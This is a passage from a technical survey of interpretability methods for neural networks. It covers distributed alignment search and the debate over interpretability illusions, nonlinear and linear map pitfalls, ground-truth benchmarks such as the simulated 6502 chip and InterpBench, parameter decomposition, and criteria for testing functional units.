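Gradient descent adjusts v to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. For a variable that needs more than one dimension, DAS learns a subspace whose size the researcher chooses. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the size.

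Geiger and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on the four-object task until the networks made no mistakes, then searched for L and R together. Guessing would give a swap accuracy of 0.50. In the first layer of networks with 16 neurons per layer, the best subspaces reached 1.00, the best neuron groups found by brute force reached 0.60, and the neuron groups closest to the learned subspaces reached 0.73. The subspaces' accuracy fell to 0.57 in the second layer and to chance in the third. When the algorithm's only variable was instead the identity of the first object, DAS did no better than about chance in the first layer.

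The first-layer result is good evidence that the network compares the objects in pairs. The comparison with neurons is less convincing, because the brute-force search tried only windows of neighbouring neurons. Also, the published accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

A successful swap shows something different in DAS than in ordinary patching, where the experimenter chooses a part and then sees what it does. DAS searches a continuous range of directions for one that produces the desired effect, so finding an effect is less surprising.

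### A successful patch through an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a network in which a direction passes the test for the wrong reason. For an input x, the network's hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore always equals x, and only the third value carries the input to it. The first value has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

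Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0). At length one, this is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source (5, 0, 5) has a coordinate of 5/√2 along it and the base (1, 0, 1) has 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by the direction gives (2, 2, 0). The patched values are

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly without changing the third value. Patching the first value alone would leave the output at 1 because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second alone would change nothing because it is zero on both inputs. Patching along the combined direction changes the second value by an amount set by the difference between the inputs in the first. Makelov and colleagues call the first value causally disconnected, the second dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

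They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about one person giving something to another. A typical sentence mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the giver and stops just before the recipient's name. The model correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little.

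Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in that feed-forward network and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The figures in brackets show how often its answer switched.

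| What they patched | Feed-forward network, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| All activations | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the feed-forward network, the disconnected part is the part that the down-projection maps to zero, which covers at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. Removing this part from the learned direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole feed-forward network made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, removing the part that has no effect on three of the name-copying heads made much less difference.

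Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the feed-forward network learned. They expect to find such directions in any feed-forward network that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

In a second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions that made the model give one landmark's location when asked about another. Removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect, and patching all the activations in the same feed-forward network did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues connected this to ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to a layer's weights. Other researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the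 fact. In layers 20 to 35, the edits closely resembled changes along a single direction, which also relied on a disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact, though the edit may still be useful.

### The reply from DAS's developers

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This Wu helped develop DAS and is not the Wu of the chunking papers.) They object mainly that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction look wrong.

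In the three-value network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of this direction that the output uses is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues patch along that vector from input 5 into input 1 and get an output of only 1.8, which would make the correct direction an illusion.

The result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length one, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the patched values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. Their objection still holds in another form, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction (1, 1, 0). The output of this network uses only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of any starting direction leaves that one, and the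 test cannot distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the next step uses 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also argue that real representations will normally vary in ways that later steps ignore, so a disconnected part does not indicate a mistake. They interpret the three-value network as copying the input in two ways, as in x − x + x. The effects of patching from input 5 into input 1 match these three terms, with the output rising by 4 along (1, 1, 0), falling by 4 along (1, −1, 0), and rising by 4 when the third value is patched. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction look like the correct one. They argue that this is less of a problem in language models, where a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, and that it would be surprising if so many feed-forward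 networks contained strong signals that cancelled out exactly.

The argument about cancellation is persuasive because the effect persisted with random weights. A feed-forward network with random weights has learned nothing, so two learned signals would be unlikely to cancel in it.

Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the language-model evidence. The misleading direction in GPT-2 switched the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. They had obtained swap accuracies of around 85% in another model. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. But a researcher who required a high swap accuracy would not have been misled by this direction.

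The experiment on facts fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The algorithm was also trivial, since it only had to return the source's answer. As Wu and colleagues point out, many directions could do that without representing anything general. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

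When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward network. The two groups therefore agree about where the signal is, but not about whether the feed-forward result should count as a discovery.

### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS assumes that a rotation can expose an algorithm's variables. Networks may encode some information in a more complicated form, so researchers might want to allow nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions.

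The proof requires that different inputs produce different activation vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues showed is almost always true of language models. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its vector, calculate the algorithm's variable and put the result in one coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can produce an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map does the calculation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

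In experiments with nonlinear maps, language models with random weights reached a swap accuracy of 100% on the task with Mary and John, as did small trained models that could not do the task. On the four-object task, randomly initialised networks scored above 80%. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps worked for language models that had trained longer, so the complexity a map needs may still be informative. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

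Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. A rotation measures a difference and writes it back along the same direction. A general linear map can measure along one direction and write along another. In the three-value network, we could define new coordinates

z₁ = h₁, z₂ = h₂ − h₁/2, z₃ = h₃.

Replacing z₁ for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5, while keeping z₂ and z₃ fixed, gives hidden values of (5, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The map measured only the value that does not affect the output. If we had subtracted h₁ instead of h₁/2, the output would have been 9, so a linear map can also produce an effect unrelated to what the network computes.

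The researchers tested this with a false rule of English grammar, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They trained a rotation, followed by a linear map that acts on only two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, swapping one coordinate made the model favour verbs according to this rule. The map had connected a direction that distinguishes the subject's gender to one that changes whether the verb is singular or plural.

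The same thing happened with a plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. In the map's two-dimensional plane, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, while moving along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten.

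Removing the whole plane reduced the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a backup mechanism could have compensated for part of the plane's role, but the result makes it unlikely that the model relies on this plane to carry digits. They also prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can create such false matches.

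### Different explanations with the same score

Even when no direction is misleading, a network's behaviour and internal activity may not be enough to single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, finds that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match it in several places.

The three-value network is a simple example of the second problem. Its algorithm has one variable, x, and swapping along either (0, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 0) gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Both directions therefore have a swap accuracy of 1, and more data could not help us choose between them.

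Part of the reason is that swap accuracy compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score does not account for the algorithm's variables, its causal graph or the mechanisms connecting them. The score also covers only the pairs researchers tested, and *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score does not establish an exact match between algorithm and network.

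The test still has some use despite these problems. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, so failing the test counts against an explanation, provided the search was good enough to find a match if there was one. The formal definition is also all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to apply to explanations that are only partly right. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the inputs on which swaps match the algorithm from those on which they don't. An average accuracy of 80% could mean that the algorithm is always right about one kind of input and wrong about another, which would suggest how to correct it. In a small logic task, repeating this procedure recovered the whole algorithm from scratch.

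### Activity outside the normal range

The patched values (3, 2, 1) could never occur naturally in the three-value network, where the first and third values are always equal and the second is always zero. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Grant and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that patching, DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstructions all commonly produce activity outside a network's normal range. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. They proposed an extra term in the training loss to keep patched activity closer to normal, but it reduces departures in general without targeting the pernicious ones.

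Distance from normal activity is not enough to tell them apart. The correct patch in the three-value network changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), which no real input could produce either. This mismatch is harmless because the output ignores the first value.

A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), flags patched activations that are more than two standard deviations from normal, allowing for correlations between coordinates. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs. By that rule, the correct patch to (1, 0, 5) would be as suspect as the misleading one. The rule can also miss a misleading patch. Sutter and colleagues note that the verb direction in their false rule is active in ordinary sentences, so a patched vector can be normal for the network but not for that input.

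### Effects larger than the whole

Another warning sign is a learned direction that has more effect than all the activity at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared DAS with copying the complete activation vector. Copying involves no learning, so its effect reflects only what the network itself passes on from that place. Across 18,221 places in six small language models, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489.

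To a first approximation, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the others opposes it. In the three-value network the sum is exact, with effects of 4, −4 and 4 adding up to the total of 4.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified the sentiment of a film review containing "I cherished it". The researchers measured effects as a share of the change from replacing the whole review with one of the opposite sentiment. Copying the complete vector at "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09, while copying only the component along the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86. When they held all later attention patterns at their pre-patch values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09, so the direction had mostly worked by making later positions attend more to the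 word.

Much of the excess comes from the training objective. DAS is usually trained to raise the probability of the target answer, with no penalty for exceeding the effect of actually changing the input. At the last state before the output, the median effect with this objective was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of changing the whole input, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS from the same starting directions to match the real effect, and the median effect was within 3% of it.

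This undermines rankings that treat a larger effect as better evidence for a unit, but the size of an effect does not show which directions are misleading. The comparison would miss the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), which has exactly the same effect as copying all three values. It would flag the direction in GPT-2's residual stream, which both sides of the earlier dispute consider a success, because that direction has a larger effect than the complete vector (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore present their comparison as a check on the size of an effect, not on whether the direction is right.

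### When a causal match is informative

A match is more informative if the same search fails when there is no match to find. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise swap accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high score in a large model should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained model of the same size. The false rule about gender and verbs suggests a second control: searching for an algorithm that the network certainly does not follow. If the search also finds a high-scoring map for that algorithm, a high score for a plausible one means little.

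The choice of input pairs also affects whether a direction that only carries the source's answer can pass the test. Such a direction will fail in the four-object task, where a swap can require an answer that neither input would give, but it will pass if the algorithm's prediction always equals the source's answer.

Evidence about the components before and after a subspace can rule out the possibility that it affects the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues gathered such evidence for a direction that DAS found in GPT-2's residual stream, without relying on the score DAS had optimised. They calculated which direction would most change how the name-copying heads divide their attention between the two names. The DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the earlier heads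 known to send the position signal write to the DAS direction.

Sutter and colleagues looked at where unpatched inputs lie. In a valid match for subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects were already in the region of the plane that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects were in the region that produces plural verbs. For the false rule and the carry, the unpatched inputs differed along a direction that did not affect the output, and only the patch moved them into a region where it did.

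A subspace can pass all of these checks and still consist of several units. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace they had found. In the four-object task, they could not split the subspace for "w equals x" into parts that identified the objects, with accuracies of about 0.51. They then studied BERT, an early Google language model, on a task that requires knowing whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found a subspace for this relation with a swap accuracy of 1.00, but the second rotation divided it into a part for each word, with accuracies of up to 0.98. The subspace was storing the two words separately, and later layers still had to compute whether one implied the other.

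## Systems whose working parts are known in advance

Controls can make a mistaken match in a language model less likely, but nobody can check the match against a known answer. Researchers do know the working parts of a machine that engineers designed, or of a network trained to follow a particular program. They call these known parts the ground truth, and they can test an analysis method by running it on the system and seeing whether it finds them.

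### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and interfere with any of them. They studied the chip while it started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

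In a lesion study, neuroscientists look at which abilities an animal or person loses after damage to part of the brain. Ablation is the equivalent in a neural network. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

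The chip's transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as adders and the registers that hold numbers, and no transistor is specialised for a game. A transistor can still be necessary for only one game because of the numbers that game happens to process. If it helps an adder carry a digit, for example, a fault in it may show up only when the start-up code adds certain numbers. A neuroscientist who found a cell that an animal needed for only one behaviour might conclude that the cell was specialised for it. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that the chip has transistors specialised for Donkey Kong.

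Tuning curves were misleading too. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property, such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared every transistor's rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the chip's design shows that none of the five published examples is directly related to pixel brightness. Their activity probably changed with the stage of the game, as brightness did.

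Jonas and Kording also used a method that, like an SAE, describes activity as a sum of parts with non-negative strengths. They chose six parts because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the parts with 25 known signals. Some parts matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but someone who knew only these would understand little about how the chip processes information.

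Lesion methods can be defended against this example. The lesion results were correct, since each of the 186 transistors is necessary for one game to start and not for the other two. The mistake is inferring a transistor's role from that necessity. The measurement was also crude, because it recorded only whether a first frame appeared, not how a failed run went wrong. And a single transistor is a poor candidate for a functional unit in a chip whose adders and registers each contain many transistors.

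Jonas and Kording expect to learn much more from lesions if the experimenter also controls which code the chip runs. If the chip only did addition, the harmful lesions would be in the adder and in whatever every instruction needs. They are less hopeful about damaging larger pieces. Removing the whole graphics chip might show where a function is located, but they regard this as only a first step towards understanding that function.

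### Transformers that follow a known program

Tracr compiles code written in RASP, a small programming language, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler determines what every part of the network does, so its correct description is known exactly. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition.

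Gupta and colleagues built 86 networks that are more realistic. One follows a simplified version of the circuit for the task with Mary and John, and the rest follow RASP programs. The researchers decided in advance which attention heads and feed-forward networks should carry out each step. During training, they swapped the activity of those parts between inputs and adjusted the network to match the program's answer after the same swap.

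After this training, parts outside the intended circuit can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three parts with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first part is supposed to affect the output. Copying its value from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 5 to 17, as the program predicts, so the network passes the test. But copying the second part's value instead changes the output from 5 to 9. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised the network whenever swapping a part outside the intended circuit changed the output.

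They then used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, clearly beat a method that learns which parts it can mask (p ≈ 0.0004). The difference between the two had been less clear in an earlier comparison on other networks. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did badly in its basic form but was competitive with ACDC when it used integrated gradients.

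ACDC's success is evidence for lesion-like methods, at least on networks that perform a single task. But the benchmark makes the task easier in two ways. The candidates are whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, so a method only has to pick the right ones from a list and doesn't have to decide where each unit begins and ends. Training also taught these circuits to respond cleanly to swaps, which probably helps methods that rely on swaps. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because a network with a single task has too few features to show superposition.

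Models trained on board games offer many more known features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used language models trained on chess and Othello transcripts. The moves determine the state of the board, so researchers can score an SAE by how well its features match facts such as a knight being on f3. A new training method that gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty improved the scores.

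In board-game models, the ground truth describes the game rather than the network's computation. For example, a network might record whether a piece belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black or white. An SAE that correctly found those units would score badly if its features were tested against piece color. A high score is also evidence only that a feature tracks the board. The model might use something else to choose its moves.

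### Looking for units in the weights

SAEs and causal searches look for units in a network's activations, while parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights used to compute those activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

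A small network that compresses five features into two numbers and then rebuilds them shows what this means. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. If only the third feature is active, the network needs only the third column of W. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. Each also has rank one, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, which measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another.

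Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with arbitrary components. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network with only the k most important ones and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty keeps the components' rank low. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of computing power. The results also depend heavily on k, and researchers would not normally know the right value in advance.

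Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) changed both of these features in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and train small extra networks to predict a number g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. During training, they multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1 and require the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 is therefore always left intact, while a piece with g = 0 may be reduced by any amount or removed. A penalty pushes g towards zero, so g should stay high only when the output depends on the piece.

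Both methods recovered the expected columns of W. In the table, a cosine of 1 means a component points in exactly the right direction, and a length ratio of 1 means it has the right size.

| Compression | Cosine, attribution-based | Length ratio, attribution-based | Cosine, stochastic | Length ratio, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

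In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input feature, so the functions had to share neurons. Braun and colleagues found a component for each function. The output usually changed little when they removed half of all the components but kept those for the active inputs, and the error was much larger when they removed those too. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this was more common when they split the 50 neurons across two layers.

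The two methods gave different results for the weights that carry the neurons' results to the output. The attribution-based method divided these weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network uses together on every input, which makes them one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect. They now think the attribution-based result came from a badly chosen k, and the stochastic decomposition matches the neurons' contributions more closely. But when they set the penalty on g too high, the stochastic method also divided the weights into roughly one piece per function, with larger errors. Although they knew what task the network had learned, they had to infer how it performed the task, partly from the methods they were testing.

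In a variant of the five-feature network, Bushnaq and colleagues added a step that passes the network's two numbers on unchanged. An SAE-like method could describe such a step with ever more specialised features, but the stochastic method found two pieces, the smallest possible number. However, any two directions at right angles would give pieces that add up to the same step, just as rotated axes described the same activity in the first section. The choice of pieces is therefore arbitrary, and the functional unit is the whole plane.

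### Removing unused components in any combination

Testing a reconstruction checks only the case in which all the active units are present and everything else is absent. The stochastic method also requires that, if a component is unused on a given input, removing all or part of it makes no difference, whatever happens to the other unused components.

Suppose a network computes y = 2x with a single weight. We could split that weight into three components of 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2, and claim that the network uses only the first component on one input, only the second on another, and never the third. On the first input, the first component alone gives the correct output of 2x, and so do all three together. But if we remove only the third, the output is 4x, so the output does depend on the supposedly unused components.

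*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole dataset. One could invent a component for each training input that reproduces the network's output on that input, then add a final component to make the total correct. Each input would need only one component, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the result would be a look-up table that doesn't explain how the network works. The table fails when the components treated as unused are present in different combinations.

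A test that removes all the supposedly unused components at once could miss components that cancel each other. If one changes an output by 4 and another by −4, removing both has no effect. Removing just one changes the output and reveals that both are involved.

Components can pass the stricter test without being functional units. Suppose a layer represents blue as 1 and red as −1, and a square as 1 and a circle as −1. The next step reads only the colour, so its weights are (1, 0). We can split these weights into (½, ½) and (½, −½). On a blue square, which is (1, 1), the first component gives 1 and the second gives 0. On a blue circle, which is (1, −1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. On each red shape, one component gives −1 and the other gives 0. One component therefore always produces the whole output, and we can remove any amount of the other without changing the result. The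 split passes the test on all four shapes, even though the network uses colour as a single feature.

### From toy networks to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this approach to a two-layer transformer trained on a copying task, and to GPT-2 Small on a few facts, such as which sport Tiger Woods plays. According to the paper, when a decomposition covers only a small part of what a model does, training can add new computation to the unused components, so the result may work without describing the original model.

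The 2026 method from Bushnaq and colleagues was the first to decompose a full language model in this way, though a small one with four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition has tens of thousands of pieces, too many to test every combination, so the method adds an adversary to the random ablations. The adversary adjusts, step by step, how much of each supposedly unused piece to keep, to damage the output as much as possible. Training also penalises pieces that the model uses often. In the example with colours and shapes, this penalty would favour the wrong answer, because each half of the split is used only half as often as the original.

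Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of them did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. With only the needed pieces, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently). In SAE-like methods, by contrast, the number of features in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

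The pieces soon failed the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original. It rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unused pieces can completely change the output. They argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many pieces that hardly matter in practice. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

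Even so, the test showed that one explanation was incomplete. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that could make this prediction with the rest removed, but the prediction failed completely when the adversary could restore some of the removed pieces. For the same prediction after "< u", a search that included the adversary kept 162 pieces. Researchers who study circuits of neurons usually ablate everything outside the circuit at once, so their circuits could be incomplete in the same way.

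Some units in the decomposition also cross the boundaries of attention heads. Several heads in one layer attend mainly to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between two of these units, which span all the heads, eliminated this behaviour in every head where it had been substantial. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would have described one mechanism several times.

Results from September 2026 cast doubt on the researchers' claim, in a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that their approach is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model then saw five texts, four of which activated a given piece, and had to pick the one that did not. Guessing would score 0.20.

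| Model | Adversarial method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues' method uses an SAE-like encoder to determine when each piece is active, and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix instead of the whole model's output. In Qwen, removing the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. They measured this using features from a separate SAE, which probably favours their method because it is also based on an SAE. They also ran the adversarial method themselves, and another team might have got better results from it.

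The new method scales to larger models partly because it doesn't require that unused pieces be removable in any combination. The method that does require this has so far worked only on small models. When Cao and colleagues tried adding the ablation losses, the effects on their scores were mixed or negative. But those scores mostly measure whether pieces are readable, distinct and selective, and a look-up table could do well on all three.

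### What carries over to trained networks

A method that fails on a simple built system is unlikely to be reliable on a complicated trained one, provided the built system isn't harder in some relevant way. This condition matters for the microprocessor because nearly half of its transistors were individually necessary for all three games, whereas a trained network may have backups for a part that an experimenter removes. The lesion results show that necessity is a poor guide to a part's role, but we can't use them to predict how often ablating a neuron will have an effect.

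A method's success on a built system is harder to generalize because researchers usually design the system to suit the method's assumptions. In the small compression network, features are independent and rarely active together, and each has its own column of weights. In the earlier test with artificial features, making some of them rare was enough for the TopK SAE to miss most of them.

Knowing the correct units also helps researchers choose their settings. In the network with 100 functions, the pieces matched the expected functions only when the penalty on g was neither too low nor too high. Someone decomposing a language model has no known functions to compare against. They can measure prediction errors and count the active pieces, but these measurements may not identify the setting that recovers the right units.

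Researchers can at least check whether a built network responds to analysis like one trained only to give the right answers. Gupta and colleagues did this for 11 tasks, comparing both their own networks and compiled ones with ordinary trained networks. They ablated the parts that ACDC, a circuit-finding method, had rejected at different thresholds and measured accuracy. Across thresholds, their networks resembled the ordinary ones in accuracy more closely than the compiled networks did. This makes the benchmark more credible for comparing circuit-finding methods, but an ordinary network may have learned a different program from the one its counterpart was built to follow.

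A trained network may have no parts as distinct as those of a compiled program. Bushnaq and colleagues call their components candidates for a network's true mechanisms, and they acknowledge that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

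## How to design a test of functional units

Each of the cases discussed so far provides only part of the evidence that a complete test of a functional unit would require.

| Case | How researchers defined the unit | Independent measure | Null baseline | Intervention | What remained unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players' chunks | Pieces placed less than two seconds apart | Relations between pieces on the board | Random boards; all possible pairs of pieces | Only on what players saw or heard | That memory stores a group as one item, not as links between pairs |
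| Activity patterns, Wu and colleagues | Average activity of neurons that stay steady when a word occurs | None: word labels both define and test the pattern | Untrained recurrent networks; none for LLaMA-3 | Setting the neurons to their averages or to zero | That these neurons matter more than others |
| Multi-token words, Feucht and colleagues | Tokens that become harder to read at a word's last position | Spaces and lists of names | Other tokens, but no random sequences | None on the extracted sequences | Where individual units begin and end |
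| Sparse features, Korznikov and colleagues | Directions that rebuild activations with few active at once | Known features in artificial data; labelled concepts in real models | Autoencoders with random parts | Editing facts | That the features match those of a real model |
| Neurons, Arora and colleagues | Coordinates fixed by the architecture | New sentence pairs | Sparse features, but no random rotation | Averaging the activity inside or outside a circuit | That later layers use each neuron separately |
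| Subspaces, Makelov and colleagues | Directions that change the answer when swapped | Links to attention heads with known roles | Random feed-forward weights | Swapping activity along the direction | That a subspace is one unit |
| Microprocessor, Jonas and Kording | Single transistors | The chip's design | None | Forcing a transistor to stay on | That the findings apply to trained networks |

The work on chess positions and multi-token words provided independent evidence about boundaries but did not include interventions on the extracted units. Researchers used interventions to help choose the subspaces, so those interventions cannot also serve as an independent test.

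### Network counterparts of the chess criteria

Chase and Simon's main measure was time, which has no direct equivalent in a standard transformer. Every token passes through the same layers, so a familiar word takes as long as an unfamiliar one. The nearest substitute is depth, the first layer at which a probe or the model itself can decode the unit. If a model processes "polar bear" as a unit, information about the animal should appear at the token "bear" within a few layers.

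Depth is an imperfect substitute. A layer can process all positions in a text together, so no step corresponds to a player finishing one chunk and searching for the next. The layer at which a probe first succeeds also depends on the probe, since a more flexible one will often succeed earlier. Any probe can identify a single token before the first layer, whether or not later layers use that token.

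Counting steps works better in networks that can vary how long they run, which a recurrent network that reads one letter per step can't do. A reasoning model can vary how much intermediate text it writes before it answers, but the length of that text also depends on the style it learned in training.

To get a counterpart to a player's mistakes, the experimenter adds noise to the network's activity and checks whether the elements of a proposed unit survive or disappear together. Unlike a player's mistakes, the noise is the experimenter's choice, and a poor choice can make separate elements look like a unit.

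If there is a boundary between two units, changing one element should affect another element of the same unit more than an element of the next unit. Busigin and Pinter came close to measuring this when they patched split words. The analogy is weaker for phrases, because "polar" makes "bear" more likely in ordinary text, and a network that had learned only which word tends to follow which would also show strong dependence between them. The test should therefore compare such pairs with equally predictable pairs whose words belong to different phrases.

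Random chessboards have two counterparts in tests of networks. One is shuffled text, since shuffling can break up familiar phrases as randomising a board breaks up familiar chunks. The other is ordinary text run through an untrained network, which instead tests whether the result depends on learning at all.

An experimenter can shuffle text by moving whole phrases around intact or by scrambling words across phrases. Both make the text strange, which may disrupt a language model's processing for reasons unrelated to units. But only the second breaks up phrases such as "polar bear", so comparing the two shuffles is a better test of whether the model uses phrases as units than comparing shuffled text with normal text.

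An untrained network is a poor analogue of a chess beginner, because a beginner can already see that a row of pawns belongs together. Copies of one network saved at different stages of training would be better analogues of players of different strengths.

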